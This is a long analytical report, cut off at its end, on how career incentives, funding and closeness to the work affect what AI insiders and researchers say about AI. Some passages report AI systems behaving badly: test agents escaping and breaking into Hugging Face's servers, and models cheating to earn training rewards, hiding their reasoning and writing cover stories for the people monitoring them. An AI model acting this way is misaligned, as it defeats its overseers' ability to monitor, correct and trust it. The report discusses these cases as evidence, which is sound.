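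The number of papers on a topic tends to rise and then fall even when no star scientist dies. Azoulay and colleagues therefore matched the subfields of stars who had died with 31,142 others, built around papers by stars who had lived. The matched papers had appeared in the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations, and their star authors were close in age. The researchers measured the effect of a death as the change in the dead star's subfields minus the change in the matched ones.

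After a star's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by people who had never written with the star rose by 8.6%. Among this second group's papers, those that ended up in the most-cited 1% of their year rose by about 38%, while the less-cited half showed no clear change. Most of the new authors had done little or no work in the subfield before, and they drew on ideas from outside it.

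In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars had sat on the panels that award federal research grants and another three had edited journals, so few could have used those positions to suppress ideas they disliked. The rise was largest where the star had been most eminent, and Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders had not wanted to compete with someone so prominent. Newcomers also seemed to stay away more often when the star's former collaborators sat on grant panels or held much of the subfield's funding, although those comparisons can't establish a cause and several were statistically uncertain.

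The study is good evidence of barriers to entry but not of biased belief, because the researchers counted who published and didn't measure what the stars thought of rival ideas. Even if the stars had judged every idea fairly, outsiders could still have expected to lose the competition for grants and attention. The newcomers also mostly didn't overturn what the subfield already believed. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier studies had found little support for the claim that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices do.

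They also warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, such as those where expensive equipment leaves only a few large teams. Leading AI research looks a lot like such a field. The barrier there may be even higher, since a student who doubts that scaling will work would need a great deal of computing power to prove the point. That student can easily choose another topic, and if many do, the literature will contain few challenges to scaling, which readers may mistake for agreement.

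### Shares, exit terms and three dismissals

Shares give an employee a stake in the technology's success, and they can also affect what she says if her employer can take them away.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used to ask departing staff to promise not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused when he left in 2024, although refusing could have cost him $2 million, according to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander. OpenAI dropped the terms that May, after press reports about them.

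Such terms make doubts among people who leave a lab look rarer and more extreme than they are. Suppose 40 people leave with doubts about the lab's safety, 30 of them moderately worried and 10 terrified. If the penalty silences all 30 of the moderately worried and half of the terrified, the public hears from only five people, all of them terrified. Kokotajlo now puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, so he may be a poor guide to what quieter leavers thought.

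In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, who was METR's technical contact inside the company; Mikita Balesni, who also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, who managed safety programmes.

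OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, adds that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but disclosed no specifics.

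The researchers replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Their account differs for each person:

- **Korbak** wrote on social media that OpenAI told him, without putting it in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, the company was still developing its policies for the investigation while he worked on it.
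- **Wang** said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, she had asked it to remove the access, and it had failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- **Balesni** had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, which means that people can still check a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. The letter describes him as removing sensitive details before he shared anything and acting with the knowledge of senior people. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

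They also denied having leaked a story about OpenAI's Astra model being harder to monitor, which they said had undermined their own work.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. People who investigate a security breach handle unusually sensitive material, and a company may have good reason to dismiss anyone who is careless with it. But if the policies were changing during the investigation, it is hard to see how they could have been "clear". Both sides have reputations to protect, and OpenAI has not published the findings that could settle the matter.

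The dismissals could silence other staff even if they were justified, because people respond to what they think the rules are. Wang warned her former colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026).

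Before this, 394 of OpenAI's staff had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition for slower and more careful AI development, according to Korbak and colleagues. But people who sign a petition share the risk with hundreds of others, while someone who tells an outside evaluator about a particular problem bears it alone. Dismissals may therefore keep outsiders from getting the specific information they need to judge a model, even if general warnings continue.

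### The warnings of autumn 2026

Career incentives do not reliably keep insiders quiet, as the many safety warnings they gave the public in the second half of 2026 show. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who worked on training Anthropic's models, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If that is true, insiders were hiding their fear of the technology because of the penalties for speaking openly, and outsiders who relied on public statements would have underestimated it.

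Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) collects reactions from people who kept their jobs. Hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and was not sure. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, said he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Nobody had offered him that trade, so he gave up little by saying so. Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence of sincerity, since by Alexander's estimate it probably cost him millions of dollars in shares.

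Some staff also said they were speaking up now because companies will need their researchers less, and can more easily ignore them, as AI takes over more of the work of building AI. A career penalty that kept people quiet for years may then no longer deter them, because they expect to lose their influence anyway.

Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% the day after Coxon resigned, and stayed at Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, soon went further than most of his staff by calling for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective, which could have caused a catastrophe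 if they had been more capable. He proposed that labs admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and a pace, and that governments seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states.

In November Axios reported, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their most capable internal models were safe to release (summarised in Parekh 2026, in *AI*). The sources described two technical problems. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating. The most advanced models also showed signs of hiding their reasoning, or of writing a cover story for the people who monitored them. Some sources thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had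 adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that the hardest safety work was still ahead.

Two dozen people cannot show what most employees think, especially since people with strong fears have more reason to talk to a reporter. But the two dozen had probably seen models that outsiders had not. Anonymity also made it less risky for them to speak candidly, although readers cannot check who they were or what they stood to gain.

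Other insiders dismissed the fears. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, called them "made up" (Martindale, 2026, *AI leaders clash over safety fears*). Alexander reports that Yann LeCun isn't worried either. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, and now runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

Both men have a financial interest in AI, but so does Amodei, so that alone does not explain the disagreement. The kind of interest might explain some of it. Nvidia sells the chips on which labs train their models, and a slowdown could cost it sales. Martindale also found that the leading Western labs favoured outside governance while supporters of open-weight models, which anyone can download, were much less keen, as one would expect if each group preferred the rules that hurt it least. LeCun may have a simpler reason,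 since he has long argued that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Some commentators think AI companies talk about catastrophe to make money. Alexander describes three versions of this accusation. One is that danger is good advertising, because a system powerful enough to kill everyone would seem capable of doing a company's office work. Another is that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms, such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular version is regulatory capture, in which the leading companies persuade governments that only they can be trusted with the technology.

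Alexander calls all three versions "clearly false" and offers three premises against them. He is not neutral, since he helped Kokotajlo write *AI 2027*, a scenario about how AI might cause a catastrophe. But readers can check his premises without trusting him.

He begins with the premise that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or higher. He also cites Hinton, Bengio, and people who left AI companies to warn the public.

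This shows that many people without a company to promote share the fear. It doesn't show that they are just as worried as company staff, because Alexander gives no matching figure for staff. Hinton is an awkward example of an independent expert, since he worked at Google until 2023. Outside academics still work within the same paradigm, and they may gain grants and attention if the public thinks their subject is important. But none of this gives them a reason to help OpenAI or Anthropic sell anything, so the premise is true in its weaker form, which is all the argument needs.

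The next premise is that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Alexander's best evidence is a 62-page transcript from October 2013, in which Amodei discussed strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others who feared that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could destroy humanity. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not work in technology. By 2017 he worked at OpenAI and publicly worried about an arms race between AI developers. He hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

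The transcript makes it very hard to believe that Amodei invented the danger for commercial reasons. The evidence from 2017 is weaker, because OpenAI already needed money and attention by then. It also shows that the company's leaders disagreed, so Amodei's record doesn't show that everyone who now says similar things is sincere.

The current warning also differs somewhat from the old one. Amodei writes that slowing down "made little sense" when people proposed it in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. His fear is old, but his call for a slowdown is new, and an accusation of regulatory capture concerns the policy he supports rather than the fear behind it. He made that call three months after Anthropic began the process of going public. He also wrote that leading developers would keep their commercial advantage in a coordinated slowdown.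 A critic could fairly point out that a company near the front would like an agreement that preserves everyone's position.

Alexander's last premise is that a corporate plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". He has a point, since a company that describes its product as a possible cause of extinction invites regulation, frightens some customers and gives its staff a reason to quit. Amodei also committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators whether or not its rivals did the same, which would be odd if the warnings were a bluff. But companies sometimes do foolish things, and this strategy could be clever if new rules burdened smaller rivals more. This is the weakest of the three premises, because it depends on guesses about what would be profitable.

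Insiders' unflattering statements about their companies also test the marketing theory. A company might hint in an advertisement that its model is dangerously powerful, but would hardly mention that it has no way to control what comes next. Yet Chen (2026) reports in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* that Hubinger said Anthropic has "no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment here means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Coxon and Kokotajlo kept warning after leaving their jobs, when they no longer had an employer to promote.

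The evidence therefore counts strongly against the idea that companies made up the danger. Executives who sincerely fear AI could still let business interests influence when they say so or which remedies they support. Motivated reasoning could have the same effect without any plan, if a founder finds the remedy that suits his company slightly more convincing than he should.

### Do worried insiders trust their own methods too much?

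Someone can warn that AI is dangerous and still give too little weight to the warning that her own lab's methods won't be enough. Selection in hiring could produce both attitudes. Suppose 1,000 researchers are split evenly into four groups, according to whether they fear AI and whether they trust a particular lab to reduce the danger. The lab hires 60 people who fear AI and trust the lab, 30 who trust it without fearing AI, and five from each of the other two groups. Of its 100 employees, 65 fear AI and 90 trust the lab, compared with half of all researchers in each case. The staff would sound unusually worried to the public while being unusually confident that they were the right people to do the work.

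Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan does not sound like overconfidence. His estimate of extinction risk is harder to judge, because such an estimate has several parts. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 40% chance that nobody will know how to align it by then, and a 50% chance that an unaligned one would kill everyone. Multiplying these gives 10%. If the 40% should be 80%, the total becomes 20%. These are not Hubinger's numbers, but they show how a person could give a frightening total and still put her own field's chance of success at 60% when it should be 20%. Outsiders would need to see the separate parts of an insider's estimate to detect that.

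Amodei is more hopeful about methods. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He argues that current models are good enough at deception and cheating to be worth studying, whereas studying earlier ones was like learning human psychology from bacteria. In Kuhn's terms, he treats alignment as a puzzle. The main doubt is whether lessons from today's models will apply to much more capable ones. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people will be able to trick them, and that many current safety methods would then fail.

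This is a convenient belief for a man who runs an AI company, because it lets him keep building. But Coxon, who gave up his job, is at least as hopeful about what more time would allow. He wrote that "if we go slower we can take risk to 0%", although he thought this would require radical action. The belief is therefore not limited to people who profit from it, and may come more from shared training than from money.

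The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed were more cautious about methods. They wrote that the industry does not yet know how to develop unmonitorable models safely, that models are becoming harder to monitor, and that companies should not take steps that make this worse. Whatever the reasons for their dismissal, they did not discount this warning, even though they had built careers on the speciality it concerned and heeding it would have restricted what their employer could build.

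People can also stay at a lab without trusting its methods if they think that somebody will build superintelligence anyway and that a careful lab makes the outcome slightly less bad. Coxon disagreed with Anthropic's leaders about this. He thought the United States and China might negotiate an alternative to their race, and accused the company of justifying its part in that race by "a belief in its inevitability". The belief may be correct, but it is another one that a lab's staff have reason to want, because their jobs would be much harder to justify without it.

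## Funding dependence

University researchers who rely on an AI company for grants, computers or data have a reason to keep its goodwill, even though it cannot fire them. Their dependence could produce a funding effect, in which sponsored research favours the sponsor's interests more often than other research does. The effect is a pattern across many studies and can arise even when every researcher is honest.

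### How money can change what the public learns

Suppose a company pays for research on whether its chatbot gives good medical advice. It could choose a convenient question, such as how patients phrase their requests, instead of how often the chatbot is wrong. It could favour a study that compares the chatbot with a hurried web search rather than with a doctor. It could publish the study that went well and shelve two that didn't. The researchers could interpret a mixed result as promising. And if only the company has records of real conversations, it controls whether anyone else can check the findings.

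*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes real cases, mostly from social media. In one study of benefits to users' well-being, researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook, counted a result as significant if the probability of getting one at least that strong by chance was below 10%. A later collaboration between Meta and academics found that people who left the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. The probability of a result that strong by chance was 1.5%, but it rose to 7.6% after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run, and they reported no significant effect. The correction was good practice, but under the 10% threshold used in the well-being study, the same result would have counted as an effect on voting.

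A company that controls data can mislead researchers without intending to. Academics who joined a Meta data-sharing programme waited almost two years for the data, and had published several papers before anyone discovered that it lacked nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues saw no sign that Meta did this deliberately, but outsiders had nothing to check the data against.

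A company can also fund only researchers whose methods or opinions already suit it, without trying to influence their work. This is known as "industrial selection". Drug companies once supported heart researchers whose methods tended to make drugs for irregular heartbeats look safe and effective, and some of those researchers became prominent partly because of the money. Like hiring at an AI lab, such funding can shift the balance of opinion in a field without anyone changing their mind.

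Weak disclosure makes all of this harder to detect. Meta's research blog names more than 1,000 people who received its awards or fellowships, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 papers in which independent academics acknowledged its funding. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a recipient may have written several papers or none. Bak-Coleman and colleagues' main example from AI is Timnit Gebru, who said Google fired her after she refused to retract a paper on problems with large language models. Cases like these show that influence is possible but don't establish how common it is.

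### What medicine has measured

Medical researchers can estimate the size of the funding effect because so many of their studies test whether a product works. The main source is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37).

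Suppose 100 of 200 independent studies find that a product works. At this ratio, 127 of 200 sponsored studies would find the same, with a plausible range of 117 to 137. A doctor who reads one of the 127 can't tell whether it is one of the 27 extra favourable studies. But those make up only about a fifth of the 127, so she would be wrong to ignore sponsored research altogether.

The extra results could have an innocent explanation, since companies may pay mainly for trials of products that already look promising. Cochrane still concluded that there was an industry bias that the standard checks do not explain. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of those checks and better on blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who received which treatment. A carefully run trial can pass such checks even if it compares the product with a weak alternative.

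Interpretations of results were also more generous in sponsored studies. Conclusions agreed with results 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in others (0.70 to 0.98), although this estimate comes from only six papers. If conclusions and results agreed in 90 out of 100 independent studies, they would agree in about 75 out of 100 sponsored ones.

Cochrane's *Financial conflicts of interests and results, conclusions, and quality of systematic reviews* (2019) examined conflicts of interest among researchers who summarise other people's trials. Reviews with a financial conflict were 1.98 times as likely to draw conclusions favouring the treatment (confidence interval 1.26 to 3.11). The two studies that compared the reviews' numerical results found no significant difference, but they covered only 14 and 124 reviews and could have missed a real one. The pattern still suggests that a conflicted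 author's numbers are more reliable than her summary of them.

These ratios don't apply directly to AI research. A drug trial usually tests something its sponsor sells, while a company that funds AI research often gets a new method or dataset, not an evaluation of its products. The medical evidence is also weakest on whether sponsored studies understate harm, which is the question most relevant to safety warnings. Only four papers compared findings about harm, and their combined estimate ranged from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies could have been less reassuring than others or much more reassuring.

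### How far AI researchers depend on companies

Estimates of this dependence vary widely because researchers count different things. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences and counted those that acknowledged company funding. The share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, public bodies and non-profits funded about five times as many papers as companies did. The true company share is probably higher, since authors sometimes forget to acknowledge a funder.

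Counting employers gives a larger figure. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. At least one author had a company affiliation in 28% of them, and in more than a third of those from 2024. Bosten and Kleinberg treat any such affiliation as a conflict of interest, whether or not it affected the work. They also note that the field's main association does not require authors to declare conflicts, although many of the same people must do so when publishing in journals.

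Companies' dominance is much greater in computing power. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and the research group Epoch AI identified none from a university. In a survey that year, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processors at a time, and 85% had no budget to rent more. Academics still write most of the papers. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) attributes 4,851 papers on large general-purpose models to academic institutions and 1,425 to companies, although Google and Microsoft each produced more of them than any university.

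Companies also give academics credits to spend on their cloud services. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) examined a sample of 104,226 scientific papers and found that authors who acknowledged such credits were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use an open-weight model. They were about as likely as others to use AI models or build on them. This matters because outsiders cannot inspect a closed model or be sure of running the same version again. But only 940 papers acknowledged credits, and about half of the gap disappeared after adjusting for model size. Among papers with complete information about authors' countries, the gap shrank to 1.1 points and was no longer statistically significant.

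Dependence on company data is harder to measure. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) note in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that only the companies have full logs of how people use their products and reports of what went wrong. An academic who suspects that chatbots make some users more isolated may have to rely on lawsuits, press reports and the few public collections of conversations.

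### Do company papers admit fewer limitations?

Neither researchers' dependence on companies nor their citation patterns show that they hide anything. Gnewuch and Ruas describe company-funded work as increasingly "insular" because it cites other company-funded papers more than average. But the difference was only about 2 percentage points, and it was larger for publicly funded papers citing each other and for unfunded papers citing each other. Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for those with none. Part of the reason may be that companies publish widely used tools, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch. The correlation between funding and citations was 0.133, which Gnewuch and Ruas say accounts for 13.3% of the variation, but the usual method of squaring the correlation gives less than 2%.

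No study seems to compare how AI papers with and without company funding report their limitations. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it compares papers by their authors' employers rather than their funders. It covers 16,067 papers from two leading language-processing conferences, most of them published after the conferences made a limitations section compulsory. The researchers used a language model to sort the reported limitations into 40 types, then compared papers written entirely by employees of large companies with papers that had no such authors.

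Only one of the 40 types differed significantly. Authors outside large companies were more likely to admit that their work had a narrow scope (63.6% against 56.6%). Company authors could have been less candid, or outsiders may have had more to admit. One of the most common admissions about scope was that the authors had tested only certain models, often because they could not afford to run larger ones. Company authors admitted slightly more often that a method had performed poorly (9.0% against 6.9%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

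The company group was small, with a margin of error of nearly four points on its scope figure, so the comparison could have missed other differences. The researchers also identified large companies from a Forbes list of public firms, so papers from OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private at the time, would probably have ended up in the other group. Most importantly, Thaeprasit and colleagues could count only the limitations authors chose to disclose, so a paper with a serious hidden flaw would look the same as a paper without one.

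Researchers have reasons unrelated to their sponsors for hiding limitations. In interviews for *REAL ML* (2022), one machine learning researcher admitted to disclosing only a few limitations to avoid giving reviewers "fuel" to "trash their paper". Another left out possible harms to society because other papers did not mention them. Thaeprasit and colleagues also found that all kinds of authors softened bad news. A strong result came just before 23% of their admissions that a method had performed poorly, compared with about 9% if the statements had been in random order.

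Companies may have more influence over which questions researchers ask. Strauss and colleagues compared generative AI papers from five leading companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for risks that arise once people use a system, such as misinformation, bad medical advice and manipulation. About 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers covered these topics. The gap was widest for misinformation, which was covered by 8 of 1,527 company papers (0.5%) and 53 of 3,578 university papers (1.5%).

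But their counts include evidence against a simple funding effect. The companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability in general, 16% compared with 12%. They also published proportionally about twice as many papers on false statements and coding errors, which are embarrassing limits of their own products. A company has good commercial reasons to fix a chatbot that makes things up, so its interests can encourage research on a limitation as well as discourage it. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, the reports that labs publish about new models, where companies discuss some of the missing risks.

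*Unmitigated?* (2026) estimated that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest companies had not publicly acknowledged any AI risk, while developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged the most. This pattern also doesn't fit the idea that those with the most at stake admit the least. The developers may be more candid, or may just face more risks and more questions about them. Companies in general rarely mentioned misalignment, so even a company that lists many risks can leave out a serious one.

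### How a funder's test helped one method win

Funders can affect a whole field by deciding how to measure success. For decades DARPA let the leading AI laboratories largely judge themselves. An official history cited by Koch and Peterson describes programme managers who lacked the expertise to assess the work they paid for. Researchers kept a "code of silence" to avoid embarrassing one another in front of the managers, who looked for clues in the speakers' nervousness and perspiration. The funding discouraged researchers from discussing limitations, even though DARPA would have benefited from hearing about them.

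In 1985 a programme manager called Allen Sears proposed a competition. DARPA would choose a task, such as transcribing speech, and test each team's program on recordings it had not processed before. The team whose program got the most words right would win the grant, and all the teams would have to share their methods. This kind of standard test became known as a benchmark.

In the first competition, in 1987, a Carnegie Mellon program that followed hand-written rules competed against a statistical program from the firm BBN. The statistical program won narrowly, then won decisively the next year against a larger field. Some linguists had dismissed its method as "dumb engineering", but the test results, which nobody could explain away, settled the matter after years of inconclusive argument.

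Benchmarks spread to other areas of AI, and for about two decades several statistical methods competed on fairly equal terms, until a large neural network won the image-recognition contest in 2012. Bigger networks kept getting better scores, so the safest way to publish was to improve the current winner slightly. Koch and Peterson analysed 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018 and found that work on neural networks grew rapidly after 2013 while work on other methods stagnated. Large companies could afford the biggest networks. Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion on AI research in 2022, compared with a little over $6 billion from the US government.

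A benchmark that measures only accuracy exposes only some of a network's limitations. A speech recognition network scores lower if it fails on an accent in the test recordings, but not if nobody can explain how it works or if it needs far more examples than a child would. Researchers who warned about these unmeasured weaknesses were therefore asking colleagues to care about something that would not help them publish, which discouraged such warnings without any sponsor having to ask for silence.

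Neural networks outperformed their rivals, so Koch and Peterson's history does not show that funding made a worse method win. Koch and Peterson also credit benchmarks with much of the field's rapid progress. DARPA was not promoting neural networks, since a different method won its early competitions. Still, nobody can know which methods would have flourished if funders had also rewarded programs for being easy to explain or for learning from little data.

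### Who pays the critics

Critics of AI companies also need money, and funding can influence their criticism. Papert admitted that rivalry over funding partly drove his attack on neural networks. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge philanthropic support from the Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the McGovern Foundation. They belong to the AI Disclosures Project and recommend that companies disclose more data. One of the four is also affiliated with the publisher O'Reilly Media, and their paper lists copyright among the neglected risks.

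None of this makes Strauss and colleagues' counts wrong, but their interpretation deserves the same scrutiny as a drug company's. They write that corporate labs "severely neglect" the risks of AI in use. The 4% figure may justify that description, but the universities' 6% is hardly better, and the companies did more work on safety overall. Their conclusion about companies is therefore harsher than the comparison supports, much as sponsored drug studies draw conclusions that are too favorable. The more reassuring study of limitations sections deserves the same scrutiny, since three of its six authors work at Google.

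Funding may also select for certain views in safety groups, much as it does in industry. A foundation that fears human extinction will probably prefer applicants who take that fear seriously, and the people it funds may then train students and review other people's work. A foundation has no AI product to sell, so its interest differs from a company's. But a group whose donors give because they fear AI would find it awkward to report that the danger had passed, just as a company would find it awkward to report that its method had reached its limit.

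Existing data on AI funding are little help in comparing the two influences. Trişović and Sivaloganathan, for example, put grants from Google and Nvidia in the same "private" category as grants from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much AI safety research. A fair test would follow Cochrane's approach and compare papers on the same question by researchers with company, foundation and public funding. It would also have to account for fees, since some evaluators are paid by the labs they assess. Declarations of funding are necessary for such a test, but they don't show whether the money changed the findings.

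## How certainty varies with distance from the work

Funding declarations don't show what a study's authors believe, but surveys can ask them directly. Several surveys since 2023 have asked AI company staff, other AI researchers or the public what they expect of the technology. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) called it an oversimplification to assume that the people closest to a technology trust it most and strangers fear it.

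### Makers, committed users and opponents

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie developed his alternative while studying how American engineers learned to guide nuclear missiles, the subject of his 1990 book *Inventing Accuracy*. He sorted people by their distance from the work of establishing how accurate a missile was. The engineers who designed guidance systems and analysed the tests had moderate doubts. Managers and officers who were committed to the missiles and relied on the engineers' figures had the fewest doubts. People who distrusted the programme or favoured a rival weapon, such as the bomber, had the most. On a graph of uncertainty against distance, the line dips in the middle, at the committed users, and this dip is called the "certainty trough".

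The groups differ in certainty because they have different information. American crews tested missiles by firing them from California towards an atoll in the Pacific, but a real attack on the Soviet Union would have gone over the Arctic, so engineers had to judge how well the results would carry over. Small irregularities in gravity along the northern route, for example, might push a warhead off course. The engineers knew how many such judgments lay behind the official accuracy figure, but a general planning a strike mostly saw the figure. Supporters of the bomber, the missile's rival, had a strong motive to raise the question of gravity.

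At NASA, engineers trusted the shuttle far less than managers did, which fits this pattern. XCON fits it less well, because the people closest to the program mostly believed in it.

If the trough exists in AI, people who train and test models should trust them less than the executives who sell them and the firms that buy them do, and critics should trust them least. "Uncertainty" here means doubt that the technology works, so Dreyfus, who was quite certain that symbolic AI would fail, would still be at the top of MacKenzie's uncertainty curve.

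### Lahsen's climate modellers

Myanna Lahsen challenged the trough after observing and interviewing climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they dealt with. The models are large programs that project how greenhouse gases could change the climate, and people at many sites help to produce them. A scientist might write the code for clouds and take the code for oceans on trust from someone else. She has no single place on the curve because she is a maker of one part and a user of the rest.

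Lahsen also found that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to identify their models' shortcomings, and she disputed the assumption that makers are the best judges of what they make. For example, a meteorologist who studies real storms could notice that a model's storms look wrong, while the modeller is so used to the program that its storms seem normal to her.

Makers and users overlap even more at an AI company. An engineer at Anthropic may help build Claude, the company's AI model, and then use Claude to write code for its successor. A colleague who trains Claude to refuse dangerous requests starts with a network that other teams built. MacKenzie's account suggests these two people know the weak points of their own work, while Lahsen's suggests they may have stopped noticing some of them. Both accounts could be right about different weaknesses.

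A survey published in May 2026 by METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, offers some support for MacKenzie. Respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March, but METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other subgroup (METR 2026). METR thinks this may be because its staff remembered earlier findings of a gap between how productive people feel with AI and how productive they are. METR's staff are close to the work of measuring the models, though not of building them, and that kind of closeness mattered in MacKenzie's study. Another possible explanation is that sceptical people are more likely to take jobs at METR.

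### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to its own staff and to American adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. This was one of eight tasks, starting with everyday emails. For each, respondents estimated when AI would be technically able to match a skilled professional, whether or not anyone would use it that way. Staff and the public broadly agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly over the next four years.

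Park (2026) explains the method in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a summary for Korean developers. An internal poll at Anthropic drew 1,334 replies from all departments from 9 to 12 August. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults between 11 and 23 August and weighted their answers to match the US population. The Morning Consult respondents belonged to an online panel that people choose to join, so the survey has no response rate in the usual sense, and it left out adults who don't use the internet.

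Only the public could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question. The researchers left these answers out of the percentages. Counting them would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff who were unsure could only skip the question, but missing replies probably don't explain the gap. Even if half of Anthropic's staff had ignored the poll, and only 60% of that half expected a Nobel-level discovery, the company-wide figure would still be about 76%.

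The survey is a poor test of the trough, however, because "all departments" includes both the people who train Claude and the people who sell it. It also measured how many people expected a discovery, not how sure they were. If every employee thought a discovery was 55% likely, all of them could truthfully say they expected one while still having a lot of doubt.

Staff may have better evidence. IT之家's *Anthropic内部调查* (2026), which relays a story from Business Insider, notes that staff have larger budgets for AI tools and often try models before release, while more of the public does manual or service work. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% told Sacher and colleagues that it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. But if unreleased models were the main reason for the gap, staff should also have rated AI's current abilities higher. They may,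 however, have been thinking only of public models, or have been impressed by how fast the unreleased ones were improving.

Hope alone doesn't explain the staff's answers either. According to IT之家, most of them expected US unemployment, then 4.2%, to exceed 12% by 2030. Over half expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while 5% of American workers expected the same of theirs. Few people want to lose their jobs, although demand for Anthropic's products would be enormous if AI replaced most workers.

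People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong among staff and the public. Park reports that the researchers therefore think the two groups have had different experiences of AI, and doubt that they have different theories of the labour market. The finding suggests that the two groups reason alike once they have decided how capable AI will be. But motivated reasoning could affect that decision as easily as the conclusions they draw from it.

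### AI researchers in general

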